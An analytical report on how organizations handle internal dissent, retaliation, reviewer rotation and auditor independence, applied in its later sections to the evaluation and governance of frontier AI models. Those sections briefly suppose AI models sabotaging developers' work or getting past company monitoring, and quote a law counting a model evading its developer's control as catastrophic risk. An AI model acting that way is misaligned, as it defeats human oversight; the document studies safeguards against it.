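The 2000 audit, the NRC's 2014 summary and Harrison's report contain no count of how often an objection changed a decision. Such a count would still miss the manager who fixes a draft because he expects an objection. But without one, the NRC can't show that its procedures do more than document disagreement. Other agencies have a similar problem. After reviewing dissent channels at six federal agencies, Project On Government Oversight's *Stifling Dissent* reported few public success stories in which using a channel led to a change or a serious reconsideration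 of policy. (Agencies may also have changed policies without crediting a dissenter.)

### Fear of retaliation

NRC staff have become less afraid to speak up. In 1998, 45 percent thought it was safe to speak up at the agency, compared with 77 percent in 2015, according to the reprisal study. The share who thought people could tell the truth up the chain of command without fear rose from 37 percent in 2002 to 64 percent in 2015. Neither figure changed significantly between 2009 and 2015.

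In the 2015 survey, about 62 percent of employees were willing to use one of the dissent procedures and about 15 percent were not. Of those unwilling, 82 percent, or about one in eight of all employees, said they feared negative consequences. The organization could miss a serious concern if one of these employees is the person who understands a particular valve.

People who had filed non-concurrences described much worse experiences. In a survey reported in Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014), three quarters of respondents said they had received poor performance reviews after objecting, and 63 percent felt excluded from work activities. A quarter reported verbal abuse from supervisors or colleagues. Only 32 percent thought the agency had fully considered their views before deciding.

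These figures come from a small group who chose to respond, and an employee who has just lost an argument may see an ordinary bad review as punishment. The inspector general had looked into such complaints in 2010 and confirmed that several people received lower ratings right after they filed, but he could not establish that filing was the reason. A better test would compare changes in filers' ratings with changes in similar colleagues' ratings over the same period.

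The timing of a non-concurrence may also make it risky for the employee. An objection to a draft is more likely to change the outcome than one filed after the decision, but it delays work that colleagues want to finish. The 2020 directive says that nobody should hold the objector responsible for the delay, which suggests that the agency knew some people would blame the objector.

Staff rarely make formal complaints of reprisal. The reprisal study found what appeared to be five reports over three years in records from other NRC offices. Reprisal may be rare, or people who experience it may not report it. The study gives reasons to suspect underreporting. For example, the inspector general may refer a complaint back to the managers it concerns.

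Dave Lochbaum of the Union of Concerned Scientists obtained the study through a freedom of information request. His 2018 post, *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment*, draws a stronger conclusion than the study, which found that the data do not conclusively show either pervasive reprisal or a chilled work environment. The NRC redacted the figures most relevant to this dispute, the percentages from its surveys of people who had filed dissents, on the grounds that the group was so small that readers might identify individuals.

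### Three weeks instead of six months

Much of the recent pressure on the NRC has been to answer dissent faster. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance, a nonprofit that supports advanced nuclear power, accepts in its workshop report, *Report on Improving NRC Organizational Culture* (2025), that the agency must hear differing views, but wants it to match the effort to the issue's safety significance. Congress had asked for much the same in the ADVANCE Act, a law meant partly to speed up nuclear licensing.

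In March 2026 the NRC changed both procedures. It now aims to finish a differing professional opinion in 11 to 21 business days instead of 135, and a non-concurrence in 11 to 15 instead of the historical 59, according to Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026). A new screening tool ranks each issue by safety significance, and the staff handling a case work on nothing else until it is finished. In two trials, non-concurrences took an average of 7.5 days.

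Mike King, the NRC's executive director for operations, said the changes would not make reviews less thorough. A faster answer can help a dissenter, because one that takes nine months may no longer matter. Taking other work away from reviewers also seems a better way to save time than asking them to read less. Employees use the two procedures about ten times a year or fewer, so the NRC can free reviewers from other work when a case comes up.

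But someone has to judge how significant an issue is before anyone has examined it properly, and the dissenter may be objecting because colleagues have underestimated it. The two trials measured speed, so they do not show whether reviewers would have caught a difficult calculation error or whether the employees who objected thought they got a fair hearing.

### Sincere dissenters and devil's advocates

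If people are afraid to object, a company could assign someone to do it. A designated devil's advocate has permission to argue and so takes less personal risk. In a 1990 meta-analysis of laboratory studies, Charles Schwenk found that devil's advocacy led to better decisions than relying on an expert's recommendation alone. A company where no one challenges decisions would therefore probably gain something from an assigned critic.

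Sincere dissent seems to work better than assigned dissent. In *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (2001), Charlan Nemeth, Keith Brown and John Rogers compared groups in which one member sincerely held a minority view with groups in which someone played devil's advocate. The sincere dissenter stimulated more and better solutions than any of three versions of the role, including one in which the advocate was known to believe the position. People may find it easier to dismiss an argument when they know someone was told to make it.

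In *Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002), Stefan Schulz-Hardt, Marc Jochims and Dieter Frey put 201 employees and managers from companies and public organizations into groups of three. In some groups all three members had initially preferred the same option, and in others one member had preferred a different one. Some groups of each kind used a devil's advocate. The researchers then looked at whether the groups favored information that supported their preferred option over information that might count against it. Genuine disagreement reduced this bias more than devil's advocacy did. Groups whose members disagreed were also less confident, which helped explain the difference.

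These experiments give better evidence of cause than the NRC's surveys, but they measured ideas and information-seeking during a short exercise. A good search for information doesn't guarantee a good decision. The participants also couldn't lose a promotion for disagreeing. At work, a sincere dissenter may be more persuasive than a devil's advocate but also more likely to stay silent.

The experiments also don't show that assigned reviewers are useless. Berg compared his mortgage reviewers to devil's advocates, but they were free to approve or refuse a loan. That makes them more like sincere dissenters than people who have to argue one side whatever the evidence. This is one reason to ask whoever writes a counter-case, after it is finished, what they actually believe.

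### What hotline records show

Companies keep much better records of misconduct complaints than of technical disagreements. In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, Stubben and Welch (2020) studied reports that employees of US public companies made through internal systems run by a large hotline provider. They found that companies whose employees used these systems more tended to have fewer lawsuits and smaller fines later. An increase of one standard deviation in reporting was associated with 6.9 percent fewer pending lawsuits and 20.4 percent less in total settlements over three years.

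This is good evidence against treating a large number of reports as a sign of a bad company. One plausible explanation is that managers who hear about a problem early can fix it before it reaches a court. Another is that employees file more reports at companies where managers already take problems seriously, in which case the hotline itself may contribute little. Stubben and Welch could not control how many reports each company received, so they can't fully separate the two explanations.

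Most hotline reports also concern matters such as harassment, theft or fraud. A company can substantiate a report of theft by checking its accounts, but it may never learn whether an engineer was right that a safety margin was too small. The study supports giving staff a channel they trust enough to use, but it does not show that such a channel would improve risk decisions or that a company should seek more reports for their own sake.

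### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

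The researchers disputed this and accused the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and said that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Both accounts could be largely true. An AI company has good reasons to control information about its models. But a researcher who thinks an evaluator has the wrong impression may be unable to correct it without describing something confidential. If the rules are unclear about what staff may tell the evaluator, a researcher can see a conversation as part of the job while a manager sees it as a breach. The company can then punish the researcher for a breach without deciding to punish dissent, and colleagues may still conclude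 that it is safer to say nothing.

The NRC study describes a legal test for raising a reasonable inference of retaliation. Employees must provide facts indicating that they engaged in protected activity, that the employer took action against them, that those responsible knew about the activity, and that it was at least part of the reason for the action. OpenAI clearly took action against the three and, by Korbak's account, knew about the contact with METR. It is much harder for outsiders to establish whether that contact was protected and whether it was the reason for the action.

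An outsider judging OpenAI's motive for the dismissals would want to know what the researchers shared, what permission they had, and how the company had treated employees who mishandled similar information for reasons unrelated to safety. OpenAI's explanation would be more convincing if it had routinely fired those employees than if it had let them off with a warning. Much of this evidence is confidential for the same reasons that the company gave for the dismissals. The timing of the dismissals proves little, because a safety researcher who breaks an information policy will often have raised a safety concern recently.

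The NRC's rules address part of this problem in advance. Staff can discuss the details of an open differing opinion with the agency's outside advisory committees, even at a public meeting, if they coordinate with their managers and protect restricted information. The coordination requirement gives managers some control, but the rules establish that speaking to the committee is allowed, so a later dispute would be about what the employee disclosed. OpenAI's November agreements with its embedded assessors, which cover conversations with employees, could serve a similar purpose.

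### What the law protects at AI companies

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, protects some employees of frontier AI developers from retaliation for reporting a danger. It covers those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over them, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. Developers can't use contracts or policies to prevent these reports.

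The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated SB 53 or that its activities pose "a specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or evading its developer's control.

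SB 53 therefore covers some good-faith technical disagreement. A researcher who reasonably believes that a model about to be released could help someone cause a mass-casualty attack does not have to show that the company broke a rule. But a researcher who thinks the tests are too weak to tell whether the model is dangerous may not qualify, because the objection is that nobody can yet specify the danger. This part of the law does not cover disagreements about smaller harms, such as the deletion of one customer's records.

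METR is a private organization and not on the list of protected recipients, so telling only METR about a danger does not seem to qualify as a protected report. An employee who had also raised a qualifying danger with a manager would have a stronger claim. In court, SB 53 would help the employee with the question of motive. Once the employee shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway for legitimate reasons.

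The largest developers must also give covered employees a way to report these dangers anonymously within the company. They must inform officers and directors at least quarterly and send monthly updates to the person who reported, describing the status of any investigation and any action taken. That is less than the NRC gives its staff, who can get a panel of experts and a written explanation of why the agency disagrees with them.

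European Union law covers more people but focuses more on violations. Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has protected people who report breaches of the EU's AI Act, including contractors, job applicants and former employees. They are protected even if they are mistaken, as long as they had reasonable grounds to believe their report was true. If an employer treats them worse after they report, it has to prove that it had another, justified reason. The directive generally protects public disclosures only if the authorities have failed to act or the danger is urgent.

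Under the directive, a breach includes conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate systemic risks, so an engineer could argue that a very weak assessment breaches that duty. It would be harder to claim a breach if the company did a competent assessment and accepted a risk that the engineer would have refused.

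The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to protecting that engineer. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to promote a healthy risk culture, for example by letting staff communicate openly and challenge decisions about systemic risk. But the code has no procedure like the NRC's, with a panel, a written answer and a right of appeal.

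## Does rotating reviewers make their findings more accurate?

A dissent procedure helps people who want to object, but not when a reviewer has stopped noticing problems, or has noticed one but approved the same thing last year. Many organizations therefore rotate their reviewers at set intervals. Loan officers hand their borrowers to a colleague, audit partners give up their clients, and nuclear inspectors move to another plant.

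Rotation could improve reviews in two ways. A new reviewer may see problems more clearly because she has no friends at the plant and hasn't got used to the rust on the filters. The outgoing reviewer may also report a problem he has been keeping quiet about if he knows that a successor will go through his files, since he will look better reporting it himself than having it found. The first benefit starts only after the new reviewer arrives, while the second should improve reports before then. An organization has to weigh both benefits against losing whatever the old reviewer knew and never wrote down.

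### Loan officers who expected a successor

Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini (2008), in *Information and Incentives Inside the Firm*, tested these ideas at a large multinational bank in Argentina, using records on 100 loan officers and 1,248 small and medium-sized companies. Each officer recommended how much to lend to a company and rated its risk every month, so an officer who gave a bad rating was also reporting on her own lending. Officers could choose ratings of 1 to 3 at their discretion, with 3 the riskiest, while 4 and 5 were for companies already in default or foreclosure.

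The bank recommended that an officer keep a borrower for no more than three years. In the first two and a half years, the officer's chance of losing a given borrower was below 5 percent a month, but it rose above 15 percent as the three-year mark approached. That date depended on when the officer had taken over the account, not on how the company was doing, so the researchers could separate the effect of expecting a successor from the effect of a borrower getting into trouble. They also compared each rating with other banks' ratings of the same company in the same month.

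The officers' ratings became more optimistic and less useful for predicting default over the first two years. By the end of the second year, a company rated 2 was no more likely to default than one rated 1, once the researchers adjusted for other banks' ratings. By the end of the third year, when a handover was likely, officers had begun to downgrade the companies that were in trouble, and companies rated 2 were 28 percentage points more likely to default than those rated 1.

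Officers who ended up keeping their borrowers past the third year showed the same improvement, so the prospect of a handover must have been enough to cause it. The bank's computer also rated companies from their accounts and repayment history, and its ratings showed no such pattern.

Incoming officers seem to have added little. Their ratings were about as informative as those of outgoing officers. Downgrades were ten times more likely in the third year than after the handover, so most of the bad news had already been reported when the successor arrived.

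Hertzberg and colleagues explain this with a model of an officer's reputation. In an example with invented numbers, the bank thinks an officer is equally likely to be skilled or unskilled. Skilled officers' borrowers are sound 75 percent of the time, and unskilled officers' borrowers 25 percent. When a borrower is in trouble, a skilled officer notices 70 percent of the time and an unskilled one 30 percent. The bank expects officers to report what they notice.

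If an officer notices that a borrower is in trouble and reports it, the bank's confidence that he is skilled falls from 50 to 44 percent, because the trouble counts against him more than noticing it counts in his favor. If he says nothing and nobody else will look, the bank's confidence rises to 52 percent, so he does better by keeping quiet.

Then the bank announces a successor, who has an even chance of noticing the trouble. If she reports it, the bank's confidence in the first officer drops to 12.5 percent, since he apparently made a bad loan and then missed the signs. If she notices nothing either, it rises to 61 percent. If he stays silent, the bank's confidence in him now averages about 37 percent, so he is better off confessing, which leaves it at 44 percent.

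The officers' careers fit this account. Those who downgraded a company in the third year went on to manage 15 percent fewer companies. The damage to an officer's career was two to four times as large when a successor exposed the bad news instead. New officers suffered no penalty for reporting problems in their first six months. Rotation did not change how the oldest quarter of officers rated companies, perhaps because the bank had already formed an opinion of them.

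This is strong evidence that an expected handover can make people more honest, though it comes from one division of one bank. The study can't show how often a bank should rotate its officers, because all of them worked under the same rule. It also shows a weakness of any fixed term, since ratings were least accurate in the middle of each assignment, when the next handover was still far off.

### Crop loans that outlast the loan officer

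In India, rotation had the opposite effect. Bhowal, Subramanian and Tantri (2020), in *Costs of Job Rotation*, studied crop loans from a state-owned bank that also moved its officers after about three years. The farmers had no accounts and paid no taxes, so officers had to judge them mostly on soft information, such as whether a farmer was honest or had relatives who would help in a bad year. Each loan ran for twelve months with no payments along the way, so a loan made in an officer's last year would usually come due after he had left.

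Loans from the last six months of an officer's expected term were 10 percent more likely to default than loans the officers had made earlier. The increase was 18 percent for the last three months and 22 percent for the last month. Bhowal and colleagues think both the departing officer and the successor put in less effort. If a farmer defaults, each can blame the other, because the bank can't tell whether the first officer made a bad loan or the successor failed to collect the debt.

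The officers seem to have chosen borrowers less carefully when they expected to be gone before the loans were collected. Some officers stayed longer than planned and collected the loans they had made late in their terms, and these loans also did worse than earlier ones. A successor's need for time to get to know the farmers can't explain that result, because no successor was involved.

The one piece of hard information the bank had about some farmers was whether they had defaulted before. Near the end of their terms, officers became less likely to lend to farmers who had. A successor could quickly look up an old default and tell her boss, so the same officers who became less careful about what she couldn't check became more careful about what she could.

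Bhowal and colleagues reconcile their results with those from Argentina by pointing to the kind of evidence available. The Argentine companies had financial statements and made interest payments during the loan, so a successor could soon see whether a rating had been honest. Rotation exposes a reviewer who hid evidence that a successor can verify, but when the evidence is a matter of judgment, it gives both of them an excuse.

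The explanation is convincing but slightly too simple. In Argentina, the ratings that depended on the officer's discretion improved, including soft impressions of a company's managers, but the computer's ratings did not. Apparently a judgment can be soft as long as evidence to check it appears while people still remember who made it. The officers' tasks also differed, since the Argentine officer was reporting on a loan she had already made, while the Indian officer was deciding how much effort to put into a new one. An officer who is about to leave has more reason to settle old business than to take care over new business.

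### Inspectors who know the factory

Researchers have also studied whether familiarity affects inspectors and auditors. Ball, Siemsen and Shah (2017), in *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?*, studied US government inspections of medical device factories. A bad inspection result predicted later product recalls, but less well when the investigator had inspected the same factory before.

*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) examined almost 17,000 audits of working conditions at factories that supply international companies. Auditors reported fewer violations at factories they had already audited, while more experienced and better-trained teams reported more violations. These findings seem to favor rotating experienced, well-trained auditors among factories over replacing them with beginners.

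A returning auditor may find fewer violations because the factory fixed the ones he reported last time. This explanation fits the medical device study less well, because that study compared inspectors' findings with later recalls. But neither study assigned inspectors at random, and an agency might send the same person back to a factory for reasons that also affect its recalls.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, passed in 2002 after the Enron scandal, requires the lead partner on a listed US company's audit to rotate off after five years, but the audit firm can stay. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that three former heads of the US securities regulator testified in favor of making companies change audit firms as well, but Congress did not adopt the idea.

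The evidence on rotating partners is mixed. Lennox, Wu and Zhang (2014) used Chinese data on the corrections auditors required before companies published their accounts. Corrections were more frequent in the departing partner's final year and the new partner's first year, as one would expect if the prospect of a successor's scrutiny and a fresh look both helped. But Gipper, Hail and Leuz (2021), using data from the US audit regulator, found no sign that audits got worse as a partner's term went on, and little benefit from a fresh look when a new partner took over after the five-year limit. One possible reason is that American audit firms work hard to smooth the handover. The new partner also comes from the same firm, which may be reluctant to tell a client that last year's accounts were wrong.

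### State and federal examiners taking turns

Many US banks with state charters go through a different kind of rotation, in which the examining agency changes. Since the 1990s, federal law has had their state's regulator and a federal agency, either the Federal Reserve or the FDIC, take turns examining them, with one examination every 12 or 18 months. Congress wanted to spare banks from two examinations in one year, not to improve the findings.

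*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) used the schedule to compare how federal and state examiners rated the same bank. Because the law fixed whose turn it was, federal examiners were no more likely than state examiners to examine a bank in a bad year. They nevertheless downgraded banks almost twice as often. State examiners then offset some of these downgrades by upgrading more often. The gap was widest in the rating for management, which leaves the most room for judgment.

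The schedule makes it very likely that the examiner's employer affected the rating, but it is harder to show that the tougher examiner was right. Agarwal and colleagues found that states whose regulators were more lenient than their federal counterparts had more bank failures, and that a wide gap between the state and federal ratings of a particular bank predicted serious trouble there. They also found that state regulators were more lenient where local unemployment was high and where they were short of money and staff. A weak local economy could cause both leniency and bank failures, so the additional failures may not mean that the tougher examiners were more accurate.

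The state regulators' national association, CSBS (2012), objected strongly to an earlier draft. It wrote that state and federal examiners share information and often settle ratings together, so an examination can't be attributed to one agency alone. It argued that a harsher rating isn't necessarily the correct one, because rating a bank takes judgment and local knowledge. The draft had also suggested that banks had captured their state supervisors, which CSBS called insulting and unsupported.

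CSBS's complaint about capture was fair, and the 2013 version reports no support for corruption or the hope of a job in banking as explanations for the leniency. Its point about cooperation is weaker. If both sides had a hand in every rating, their ratings should have looked more alike, so cooperation would tend to hide a difference rather than create one. CSBS is right that a tougher rating is not necessarily more accurate.

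This rotation is between agencies, so it is little help in predicting what happens when one person replaces another in the same job. The same two agencies alternate, each with its own habits and its own reasons to be strict or lenient. Banks also learned the pattern, and some tidied up their balance sheets before federal examinations. Supervision became more lenient overall when alternation replaced a system in which both agencies examined a bank every time. Alternating a strict reviewer with a more lenient one can be worse than using the strict one every year.

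### Who chooses the auditor, and who pays?

In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants that pollute heavily must hire a private auditor to measure their emissions three times a year. On paper, an audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, but this rotation rule didn't help much. Duflo and her colleagues found that 29 percent of ordinary audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Some audits cost less than taking the measurements would have, which suggests that the auditors skipped some of them.

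The rotation rule could not create a threat of exposure by the next auditor, because the plant chose that auditor too. A new auditor who exposed his predecessor's lies would also have discouraged every plant in the area from hiring him.

Duflo and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator on an experiment that changed auditors' incentives. Of the 473 plants in the experiment, 233 entered the new system, according to the research funder 3ie. The regulator randomly assigned an auditor to each of these 233 plants and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent engineers returned unannounced to repeat a sample of the measurements, and auditors knew that each reading had a 20 percent chance of being checked. In the second year, auditors earned more for accurate reports.

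Auditors in the new system were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. Auditors who worked in both systems at once reported more honestly on plants in the new one, so the improvement didn't come from hiring better people. The plants' average emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the dirtiest plants, which had the most to lose from an honest report.

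This is the best evidence on reviewers' independence, because the researchers assigned plants to the two systems at random and measured actual pollution. But the experiment changed who chose the auditor, who paid and who checked the work all at once, so nobody can tell how much each change contributed, and it didn't test rotation. Repeat measurements may explain much of the effect. An auditor who invented readings at five plants, each with a 20 percent chance of being checked, would have about a two in three chance of facing at least one check.

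Short and colleagues found a similar pattern in a non-experimental study, where auditors reported fewer violations when the factory was paying them. If the reviewed company chooses and pays its reviewers, rotating them every few years mostly lets the company choose again.

### How long should an inspector stay?

Regulators set tenure limits with little of this evidence to guide them. The OCC, which supervises national banks, has traditionally moved the examiner in charge of a large bank after about five years. The NRC, which has stationed inspectors at power plants since 1978, has changed its limit repeatedly, mostly for staffing reasons.

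Each plant has resident inspectors, who live nearby and see the same managers nearly every day. A 1980 report on the program led Congress to worry that this contact might make them lose their objectivity (NRC 1999). The NRC planned to move them at least every five years. But according to GAO's *NRC Needs Alternative To Mandatory Relocation For Maintaining Objectivity Of Resident Inspectors*, the NRC did not enforce the plan at first, because a move cost an inspector an average of $7,700 and many might have resigned.

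NRC (1997) reported that by the late 1990s the inspectors were less experienced and more of them were leaving each year. In August 1998 the commission allowed tours of seven years instead of five, citing "the realities of the budget situation" (NRC (1998)). In 2024 the agency relaxed the limit further by letting managers send an inspector back to the same plant for another tour, even with no other assignment in between.

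One complaint concerned an inspector who had finished a tour at one plant, worked for several years as an NRC engineer on matters involving its owner, and then become resident inspector at the owner's plant next door. The NRC Office of the Inspector General (2025) found that the assignment broke no rule, but that the rules were inconsistent. One manual limited a tour to seven years to protect objectivity, while another now allowed repeated tours at the same place.

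In September 2025 the commission approved an increase from seven years to ten "to address the continued difficulty in staffing resident inspector program positions" (Safford, 2025, *Staff Requirements*). Commissioner Christopher Hanson, explaining his vote in *Commissioner Hanson's Comments on SECY-25-0042* (2025), wrote about how hard it is to fill jobs that force a family to move every seven years. He did not discuss objectivity. The commission also told its staff to assess later whether the change had helped with recruitment and retention. It did not ask them to check whether inspectors in their ninth year report fewer problems than those in their second, although the agency's inspection records might show this.

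The NRC has other safeguards for objectivity, which its *Oversight and Objectivity of Inspectors and Examiners at Licensee Facilities* defines as freedom from both "partiality and antagonism". A long posting can lead to antagonism as well as partiality. Every resident inspector must spend at least one week a year inspecting another site, and managers must watch inspectors at work and record their objectivity in annual reviews. In 2025 the agency missed its target for giving inspectors varied experience. Aird (2026), in *Summary of Reactor Oversight Process Self-Assessment Activities in Calendar Year 2025*, blames the government shutdown and expects a recovery in 2026. Seven resident offices were also less than 90 percent staffed.

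The limit was lengthened because of staff shortages, and that may still be a sound decision, since an office with no staff can't find problems. When the NRC compared itself with other agencies, it found none with the same concern about employees' objectivity, and the most similar agency had dropped its tour limits (NRC). But nobody has shown that a ten-year limit is as safe as a seven-year one, or that seven years was as safe as five.

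### Rotating the people who evaluate AI models

Qualified reviewers are scarcer in AI evaluation than at the NRC. Few people can judge whether a frontier model might sabotage its developer's work, and several of them already work for developers. Much of what an evaluator learns is informal, such as which team gives vague answers, which internal test everyone privately distrusts, and when to ask a follow-up question. A newcomer with METR's checklist might have accepted Anthropic's first answer about how it trained its models.

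Some of an evaluator's work leaves hard evidence that a successor can check, by rerunning a test or reading the transcripts the evaluator marked as harmless. The successor can't easily check the evaluator's impression that a strange transcript showed confusion rather than a dangerous goal. If the Indian results carry over, a departing evaluator would be careful with the tests but become careless about such impressions.

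One remedy is to record impressions as numbers. The Argentine bank could compare officers because each had to assign a number to every borrower every month. An evaluator could likewise record a probability for each important claim, such as a 20 percent chance that a model could get past the company's monitoring, with reasons and a date. His successor would make her own estimates before reading his, and someone else would ask both of them about the largest differences.

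The comparison would still reveal less than at a bank. About one in eight of the Argentine companies defaulted within a year, so the bank soon learned whose ratings had been right. AI evaluators would have to rely on smaller events, such as an incident the monitoring missed or an outside tester getting past it.

Staggered terms would limit the loss of knowledge. A team of six with eighteen-month terms could replace one member every three months, so that a newcomer always joined five people who knew the company. But the newcomer may pick up their blind spots along with their knowledge. To guard against this, she could spend her first two weeks writing down her own concerns before discussing them, as the outside reviewers of DeepMind's safety case did.

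The new inspector then needs time with her predecessor. The NRC's rules for power plants require the outgoing inspector to spend at least a week on site with the new one. The handover checklist in NRC's *Resident Inspector Site Turnover* (2025) includes possible findings that the outgoing inspector has not yet settled and trends in leakage, the sort of slow change that people overlooked at Davis-Besse. For resident inspectors at nuclear fuel facilities, NRC (2026) gives about three months as the normal overlap. That seems closer to what AI evaluators would need, since they have no manual to consult. During the overlap, each open question should have one named person responsible for it, so that the two can't later blame each other.

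Any choice of term length is a guess. Apollo Research's pilot at OpenAI lasts four months, which is too short for anyone to grow comfortable but perhaps also too short to learn where the problems are. Evaluators embedded for years risk growing too comfortable. The loan officers' ratings had lost their value within two years, and AI companies change much faster than Argentine manufacturers, so a limit of seven or ten years would be hard to defend.

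Random assignment would stop developers from choosing who evaluates them, which rotation still allows. A regulator or an independent fund could keep a list of qualified evaluators, draw one at random for each review and pay a fixed fee. The list would be short, though, so the draw might often produce someone with a conflict of interest or someone who had just left a rival and knew its secrets. The plants in Gujarat also had to accept whoever the regulator sent, and the regulator could shut them down, whereas AI developers let evaluators in by agreement.

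Spot checks need fewer people than rotation. An experienced evaluator could stay in place while a second one, chosen at random from another organization, made unannounced visits every few months to redo a fifth of the tests. Someone new would then regularly check the first evaluator's work, as a successor would, without the company having to start over with a new evaluator.

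## How could a frontier AI developer put these designs into practice?

A spot check on an AI model matters only if someone at the company has to act on the result. At most frontier developers, the chief executive or another senior leader decides how to respond, and can usually release a model despite a reviewer's objection.

### Who decides on risk today

OpenAI's staff put a new model's test results into one report and the planned safeguards into another. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, reviews both and recommends which safeguards the model needs. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's leadership can approve or reject this advice, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision. According to OpenAI (2025), the committee can delay a release until the company resolves any safety concerns.

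The advisory group is a fairly weak challenge function, because leadership can decide without it and some of its members may run teams that want the model released. The board committee has more power, although directors can act only on what they hear about. As the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) explains, when the attorneys general of California and Delaware let OpenAI restructure, they required its directors to base safety decisions only on the company's mission, not on stockholders' financial interests.

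In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, mainly to meet Californian and European rules, though OpenAI (2026) still calls the older framework the foundation of its approach. Under the new document, OpenAI records why it considers a model's risks acceptable and which foreseeable conditions would undermine that justification. DeepMind's outside reviewers wanted its safety case to include conditions like these. After an incident, OpenAI investigates the root cause but holds a retrospective only "if needed".

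There is also some doubt about who does the technical assessment. According to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team responsible for it in July, but OpenAI says the team remains.

Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's safety policy, from May 2025, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision about a model. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), they received reports on the model's capabilities and safeguards, and could ask for feedback from inside and outside the company. They then shared their decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that can elect and remove some directors. Anthropic had no standing challenge team. The Responsible Scaling Officer both approved releases and oversaw the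 policy, so Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether the job belonged to the first line or the second. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced this version with one that dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally, and explained why.

Google DeepMind discloses the least. Version 2.0 of its framework named three councils that might review a decision, but version 3.0 mentions only an "appropriate governance function". DeepMind may still use the same councils, but outsiders can't tell from version 3.0 who must approve a release or who could stop one.

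### What the published frameworks promise

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI scored the safety frameworks of twelve companies on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other industries. On risk governance, Anthropic scored 49 percent, OpenAI 35 percent and Google DeepMind 12 percent, and the median was 20 percent. A company that copied the best provision any of the twelve had for each criterion would score 75 percent, so most companies could improve their frameworks a good deal without devising new provisions.

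Ten of the twelve developers had reasonably clear procedures for deciding whether to go ahead with a model. They said much less about who would question that decision. Seven scored zero on internal audit, and only Anthropic described a dedicated executive risk officer in any detail.

Eight companies scored 10 percent or lower on risk culture. The chipmaker NVIDIA scored highest, at 75 percent, for making risk part of engineers' daily work, interviewing them about early warning signs and running regular safety drills. On speaking up, Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 each scored 90 percent. Anthropic promised an anonymous way to report violations of its policy, protection from retaliation, and a route to the board if the report concerned the Responsible Scaling Officer. This process covered noncompliance but not technical disagreements. OpenAI scored 25 percent because its framework included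 a whistleblower policy but no promise of protection from retaliation.

The scores are based only on published documents, and a company might have good practices that it doesn't publish or ignore the ones it does. For example, xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although it had committed to sharing evaluation results. The researchers also scored whether a framework included a process, not how good the process was. SaferAI had helped write G42's framework, which came second on governance. California can now fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework. The threat of a fine gives companies a reason to follow their frameworks, but also to promise less in them.

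### Three lines and an internal auditor

Schuett recommends the three lines model to AI developers despite the lack of good evidence that it reduces risk. Research leads and product managers would form the first line. A risk team under a chief risk officer would form the second, along with legal and compliance staff. Schuett would generally avoid giving second-line duties to existing safety, ethics or policy teams, because these teams rarely see themselves as responsible for risk management. Safety researchers also often build the safeguards they would have to question in a second-line role.

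Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, argues for the third line, internal audit. A chief risk officer tells the board how large the risks are, and the head of internal audit advises it on how reliable that report is. Auditors could sit in when staff discuss test results and interview them to find out whether they follow the safety framework only superficially. When OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in 2023, its members reportedly felt that he had withheld information from them. Schuett treats this as a warning about boards that depend on executives for information, though he doubts anyone can tell whether an auditor would have changed what happened.

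The evidence for internal audit is modest. Schuett cites a survey of 37 chief audit executives at multinational companies in Germany, which found that managers of audited units perceived a greater decline in risk than other managers did, though this finding concerns only managers' impressions. He also accepts that audits slow decisions, that senior managers can capture the auditors, and that few people know both AI and auditing.

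*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) works through the practical choices. Auditors could examine the model (whether tests reflect what it can really do), the systems around it (whether anyone would notice if it misbehaved) or the company's governance (whether the right people made decisions with the right information). Findings about a model go out of date fastest and cost the most to produce. Governance audits are cheap but can miss what happens in practice. The credit agency Equifax, for example, had documented procedures for handling risks and incidents before its 2017 data breach, yet had left known security holes unpatched.

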